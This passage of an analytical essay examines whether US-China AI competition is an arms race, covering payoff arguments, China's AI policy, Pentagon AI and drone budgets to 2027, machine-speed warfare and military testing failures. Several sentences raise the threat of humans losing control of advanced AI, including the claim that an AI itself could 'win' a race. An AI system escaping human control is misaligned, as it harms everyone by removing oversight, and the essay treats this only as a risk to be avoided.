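That is true only in a narrow sense. In the last row, a government loses nothing by racing, since it does just as well as one that holds back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, but this problem comes from how the payoffs rank. Their conclusion also needs their further claim that cooperation brings benefits of its own, such as joint safety research. If those benefits raise the payoff from 3 to 3.5 when neither government races, holding back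 becomes the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about the decisive strategic advantage are more convincing than their arithmetic. Even if very advanced AI could overwhelm today's AI, it might not overwhelm AI that is one step behind it, so a winner would need a long lead, which is hard to keep. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies reach about level two or three, and only level five can stop the best-resourced states from stealing a model. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb the data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, might create a long lead, but it would also raise the chance that nobody stays in control, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that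 none of this is conclusive.

In his contribution to the RAND collection, as the editors of Kreps and colleagues summarise it, James Fearon doubts that AGI could give a state a reliable way to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or block every missile. Nobody could test such a plan in advance, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect its systems from networks, so even a state with an enormous economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear power. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less sure that humans can judge this, and compare it to gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. They add that an unfounded fear of a first strike can still make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

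The same three scholars criticize Aschenbrenner's plan for a safe American lead. The plan requires China not to start a preventive war while it falls behind, and it requires Washington to use its lead to work on safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest.

Arbel and Tokson's argument that the race has no finish line is harder to make for superintelligence than for ordinary AI. They doubt that AI which improves itself would give a durable lead, since returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would still limit progress. But they grant that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, and they mainly argue instead that nobody should want to win, because building it before anyone can align it (make it reliably pursue human goals) would be "a race toward a brick wall".

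Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had put that point more directly in Time in May 2023. She argued that one party can in principle win a classic arms race, but that with AI the winner may be the AI itself, which would make rushing a losing move even for someone purely selfish. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that the ice may break if anyone sprints, but that someone else might sprint anyway, and less carefully. The more safety-minded AI companies say something similar about their rivals.

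Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, grants that companies and governments are racing but argues that this does not show that the situation rewards racing. Grace compares them to chess champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, and to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that its enemies will get theirs in first, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction between racing and having an incentive to race matters because people use the race to excuse risks imposed on everyone else and to dismiss attempts at coordination as hopeless. Both uses assume that going fast is in the racers' interest.

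### What China is trying to do

The case for racing also assumes that a rival is racing or soon will be, and there is some evidence against this. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw few signs of a race to AGI in either country. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. In October 2026 Rendall and the same two researchers reached a similar view of China, finding that it was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

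China's main recent policy on AI also fits Roff's description of the competition. In August 2025 the State Council issued a plan called "AI+" for spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Its aim is adoption, not AGI.

Some Chinese companies want more than that. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors themselves cite in a footnote an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. The state could back these companies fairly quickly if it came to share their aims, and a secret programme would not appear in public plans. Still, an ambitious company is not a national crash programme, and people can badly misjudge a rival's progress. The scientists of the original Manhattan Project feared a German atomic bomb, but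 Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one.

Rendall and his co-authors fear a real arms race. If governments come to believe that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world, this could create an intense security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to be safer make other states less safe and prompt them to respond. Even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the American story takes hold. This argument supports Roff's warning that military framing can escalate rivalry. It gives much less support to the claim that "arms race" is the wrong description, because on their account it could become the right one. As an important first step, they would bring Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. They also want states to share methods for keeping AI under control, even with rivals, because no state gains when another loses control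 of its AI. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

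## Scharre in 2021 on military spending and the risks that remain

Scharre agrees with Roff that AI is not a weapon, but because armies put AI into weapons, he also asks whether the military part of the competition is an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* he concludes that it is not, mainly because the Pentagon was spending so little on AI.

### Wallace's definition and the budget of 2020

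Scharre uses a strict version of the security studies definition, from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Wallace measures the build-up by the growth in the rivals' military spending. To count as an arms race, the rivals must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal spending growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25.

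Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about comparability and interdependence, but he thinks military spending on AI is too small for their competition to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government, which analyses federal spending, put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7 percent of a budget of over $700 billion. Doubling that research alone in one year would have raised the total budget by 0.7 percent. To raise total growth from 5 to 10 percent through AI alone, the Pentagon would have needed to spend another $35 billion on it, bringing AI spending to eight times its original level. Even if the estimate missed half of the real spending, the conclusion would stand.

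Total spending is less obviously the right measure. The naval race between Britain and Germany, one of Scharre's two standard cases, concerned one class of weapon, and people who speak of an AI arms race may mean only that spending on military AI is growing abnormally fast. Whether that narrower claim holds depends on who counts the spending. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $0.8 billion in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Cipher Brief's *Congress Needs to Keep Up with AI* gives a broader count by the Congressional Research Service, which covers all unclassified investment in AI. Deltek's market analysts search budget documents for keywords, and their *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* reports much larger sums that have been shrinking.

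| What the count covers | Period | Amount | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's AI budget request | 2021 to 2024 | $0.8bn to $1.8bn | 31% |
| Unclassified investment in AI | Five years to 2021 | $0.6bn to $2.5bn | 33% |
| Programmes that match AI keywords | 2023 to 2025 | $23.3bn to $20.9bn | −5% |

By the first two counts, military AI spending easily passed Wallace's threshold, even allowing for inflation, but by the last it did not grow at all. Small budget lines also tend to grow fast in percentage terms, since a programme that goes from $1 million to $2 million has doubled even though the increase is too small to cause alarm.

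None of these figures is comparable to the $5 billion that Scharre used. Federal News Network's *Trump budget projects doubling federal AI research spending by FY 2022* puts the Pentagon's AI budget for fiscal 2020 at $780 million, less than a sixth of Bloomberg's estimate for the same year. The smaller sum is a budget within the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, while Bloomberg's analysts looked for AI-related research across the department. Comparing Bloomberg's $5 billion for 2020 with the $1.8 billion for 2024 would therefore misleadingly suggest that military AI spending had fallen by almost two thirds. In Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, the analysts, who then counted $4 billion, also wondered whether agencies were labeling more of their work as AI to improve their chances of funding.

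### The request for 2027

The Trump administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, 44 percent more than the total for 2026. The request included $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and contested logistics (supplying troops under attack), according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The categories do not match exactly because the new sum also covers defences against drones, according to Oliverio's breakdown in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). Without logistics and personnel, the new sum is $35.8 billion, still more than double the $16.5 billion for drones and counter-drone work in the 2026 request. MeriTalk lists another $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion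 for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal".

If Congress had approved all this, Scharre's argument from spending would have been hard to defend. The extra $19 billion or so for drones and counter-drone work would alone have added nearly two percentage points to the growth of the whole budget, which would have grown at several times Wallace's threshold.

Congress has not approved it. In September the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed drones and AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon had requested mandatory funds, which are outside the annual spending bills. Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests and develops drones for the Pentagon, was to rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that only $1 billion of this was in the base budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that allows a simple majority of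 the Senate to pass budget measures. On 23 November Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress had run out of time for reconciliation. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Coons expected a final total closer to $1 trillion, near the 2026 level.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows what a smaller budget might mean for AI. The committee's bill has $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, and $14 billion for the F-35 fighter. These figures still lend some support to a criticism Scharre made a year earlier, when he mocked defence leaders who called AI their top priority and told them that their real top priority was the F-35.

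However, a military with a smaller budget could still buy many drones. Freedberg (2026) reported in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that without the extra money the department could give up some of its expensive conventional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones. Two rivals could rebuild their armed forces around autonomous weapons in this way while watching each other, and Wallace's test would not detect it because their total spending would stay the same.

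Wallace also requires the rivalry to cause the growth in military spending, and the evidence for that is mixed. The Pentagon officials who presented the drone budget pointed to the war in Ukraine. President Trump, quoted in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), spoke only of "very troubled and dangerous times". In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee named China first among four adversaries, but it also cited the low munitions stocks that American operations in 2026 had exposed. Spending to replenish those stocks or to adopt weapons used in Ukraine is not clearly a response to China.

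An arms race requires at least two competitors, and China has published no comparable figure for its spending on military AI. The best-known claim comes from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, so Wang stood to gain from American alarm. Without better Chinese figures, Scharre can conclude only that nobody has shown that there is an arms race in military AI.

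### Does private investment count?

Companies spend far more on AI than any army does. Scharre argues that counting this money would raise the totals but make the word "arms" less suitable, since most of it does not go into weapons. Wallace's definition leads to the same conclusion because it covers only military spending.

The obvious objection is that armies now use civilian models. In CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), Scharre discussed that year's dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides how the military may use AI. The dispute would make little sense if Anthropic's models had no military value. A company that trains a model for office work may also be training it for intelligence analysts, and the cost will not appear in any defence budget.

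Scharre's own historical examples give the objection some weight. Between 1830 and 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Civilian industry did much to make this possible, but nobody would call building cotton mills an arms race. Scharre therefore accepts that nations may be in a technology race. Private investment affects the balance of power, but if all of it counted as arms, every period of industrial growth would be an arms race.

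### A contest of adoption

Scharre has since put more weight on how armies use AI than on how much they buy. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Rodriguez recorded on 23 and 24 October 2025, he said that the competition is "clearly not an arms race" in the precise academic sense. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI took up about 1 percent of the defence budget and added, "That's not even a priority." This seems to be the 2020 estimate rounded up, in which case his evidence would have been five years old. The huge request for 2027 came six months after the interview.

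Scharre called the competition "a contest of adoption". He argued that Chinese laboratories may be six to twelve months behind American ones, but the American military is at least five years behind the frontier, and perhaps ten, so the laboratories' one-year lead gives it no advantage. As with tanks and aeroplanes, he argued, the advantage goes to whoever works out how to use the technology.

This view has some support. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional, not technological. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. But according to Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, the White House's emergency budget request later that month included no dedicated money for the software. Lackey discloses that his company sells such software, but his claim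 about the budget request is easy to check.

The contest is still dangerous under its new name, because armies adopt a technology by putting it into service, and an untested system can then kill people. Scharre had already explained in 2021 why states might hurry.

### The security dilemma

Scharre uses "security dilemma" instead of "arms race", as the political scientist Robert Jervis defined the term in 1978. Charles Glaser, also a political scientist, later pointed out that it is not clear why making other states less safe should be bad. A state may want its rival to feel less secure, since a nervous rival may be easier to deter. The harm comes when the rival's response leaves the first state no safer than before, or worse off. Even then, Glaser argues, competing is sometimes rational, while in other cases restraint or arms control would serve the state better.

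Scharre describes two ways in which both sides can lose. They may spend heavily for no relative gain, as in a classic arms race. They may also make war itself worse, which can happen without heavy spending. For example, fear of French work on gas helped spur Germany's interest in poison gas, which it then used in the First World War. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither army gained much. An AI budget of 0.7 percent therefore does not rule out a bad outcome.

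The term fits almost any military competition between states that distrust each other, so applying it to AI gives little indication of how severe the competition is. Scharre's case depends on the two specific dangers he goes on to describe.

### War at machine speed

Because machines react faster than people, an army that keeps people in charge of each decision might lose to one that does not, so each side automates a little more to keep up. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States would do if its competitors' "Terminators" made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Some Chinese scholars call the possible end point a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves too fast for people to make decisions. Political leaders might then be unable to stop a war because their own forces were acting faster than they could give orders.

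Scharre's main comparison is with stock markets, where programs trade in milliseconds and have contributed to "flash crashes", which are sudden, extreme price swings. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too quickly. States at war have no regulator above them that could halt the fighting.

So far this is an analogy, not an observed trend. Warships have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s, but crews have rarely used the automatic modes in combat. In the 2025 interview Scharre said that human pilots still controlled most drones in Ukraine and that drones seemed to be making the front lines more static. He expects the change to take decades, but it may come sooner. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes a Senate warning that the Pentagon is combining AI targeting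 with autonomous munitions at a pace its directive on such weapons "was not designed to contemplate". Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons.

Scharre uses the case of Stanislav Petrov to illustrate what human judgment adds. Petrov was a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He thought the odds that the attack was real were about even. But he knew the system was new, and it made no sense to him that the United States would attack with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, objected that today's language models can also weigh such context. Scharre worries that nobody has training data for a surprise nuclear attack, and that AI often does badly in situations unlike those in its training.

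Scharre allows that this competition could be an "arms race in speed" in the biological sense, which doesn't involve spending. In 1979, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described an "unstable runaway escalation" in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other. Faster foxes select for faster rabbits, and after many generations neither may be better off.

This fits poorly with the rest of the article. If the worst danger is an escalation that leaves both sides no better off, it falls under the biological meaning of "arms race" but not under Wallace's threshold. The signatories of the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons could fairly say they meant something like this. Scharre can answer that he rejects only the security studies meaning, but most people who hear "arms race" aren't thinking of Wallace's definition or Dawkins's.

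The phrase also appears in the titles of Scharre's own essay and interview, though editors often write such titles. "Killer Apps", his 2019 essay for Foreign Affairs, has the subtitle "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", and a December 2025 radio interview appeared as *Paul Scharre Explains the Global AI Arms Race* (CNAS, 2025). In the essay, he put "AI arms race" in quotation marks and called it a mistaken view of the risks. He argued then about perception, and tested the term against Wallace's definition in 2021.

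### The Osprey and the race to the bottom on safety

The other danger is that armies will field AI before testing it properly. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. It crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. One known hazard was vortex ring state, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of the 103 tests planned for this hazard. In April 2000 it caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

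The Osprey is good evidence that a military will skip tests it knows it needs, but because the deadline came from the budget and not from a foreign competitor, it is weak evidence that rivalry is the cause. Scharre's argument also depends on fear of a rival adding to existing pressures. The Osprey case doesn't show this, though it seems likely, and Scharre thinks China's army might take more risks precisely because it feels behind.

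Scharre argues that a military programme can be slow and bureaucratic overall yet reckless in places. The F-35 took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet production began before the first test flight, a decision the Pentagon's top buyer later called "acquisition malpractice". Armed forces also tolerate accidents, which caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020.

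Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think standards have already begun to fall. They argue that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China to get language models into military use without the proof of safety required of other critical systems. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later developed formal risk analysis for nuclear power during the Cold War and proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Strict safety thresholds therefore emerged during a real arms race, which suggests that rivalry does not make carelessness inevitable. Khlaaf and Myers West add that unreliable AI would give China weaknesses to exploit, so the United States could lose the advantage that is supposed to justify the shortcuts.

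### What Scharre would have states do

Scharre puts testing first because a state can improve it on its own. A 2019 RAND study found that the Pentagon's procedures were "nowhere close" to ensuring that its AI was safe and worked well. Scharre also argues that states should train their forces and design their systems so that people keep control of combat.

The next task is to convince rivals that they need not cut corners either. A state could describe its testing procedures publicly without revealing technical secrets. Costly signals, such as funding for safety research, should be more convincing than declarations. Scharre also asks governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", for reasons similar to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's. He criticises Will Roper of the Air Force for writing that "our nation must wake up fast", although he understands why someone trying to move a slow bureaucracy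 would talk that way.

Scharre's own recent writing shows how hard the advice is to follow. In *Losing the War of the Future* (CNAS, 2026), written after a 39-day war in which Iran launched over 4,400 drones, he warns that the United States must adapt or more determined competitors will eclipse it. He does not call this an arms race, but his warning could give a Chinese general as much reason to hurry as talk of a race would.

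Scharre wants rivals to agree on confidence-building measures such as codes of conduct. In 2025 he considered a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic, since no major military power supports one, but saw more hope for a ban on those that target people. A soldier can climb out of a tank and run away, he said, but "you can't stop being a person". He also wants circuit breakers that limit what an autonomous system can do without further human approval. An army competing on speed may be reluctant to accept such limits unless its rival does too.

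Scharre suggests rules for autonomous systems like those the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed on to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. He intends the rules for peacetime and does not expect them to last through a war. They are meant for incidents such as a drone boat ramming another vessel in the South China Sea when neither government wants to fight over it.
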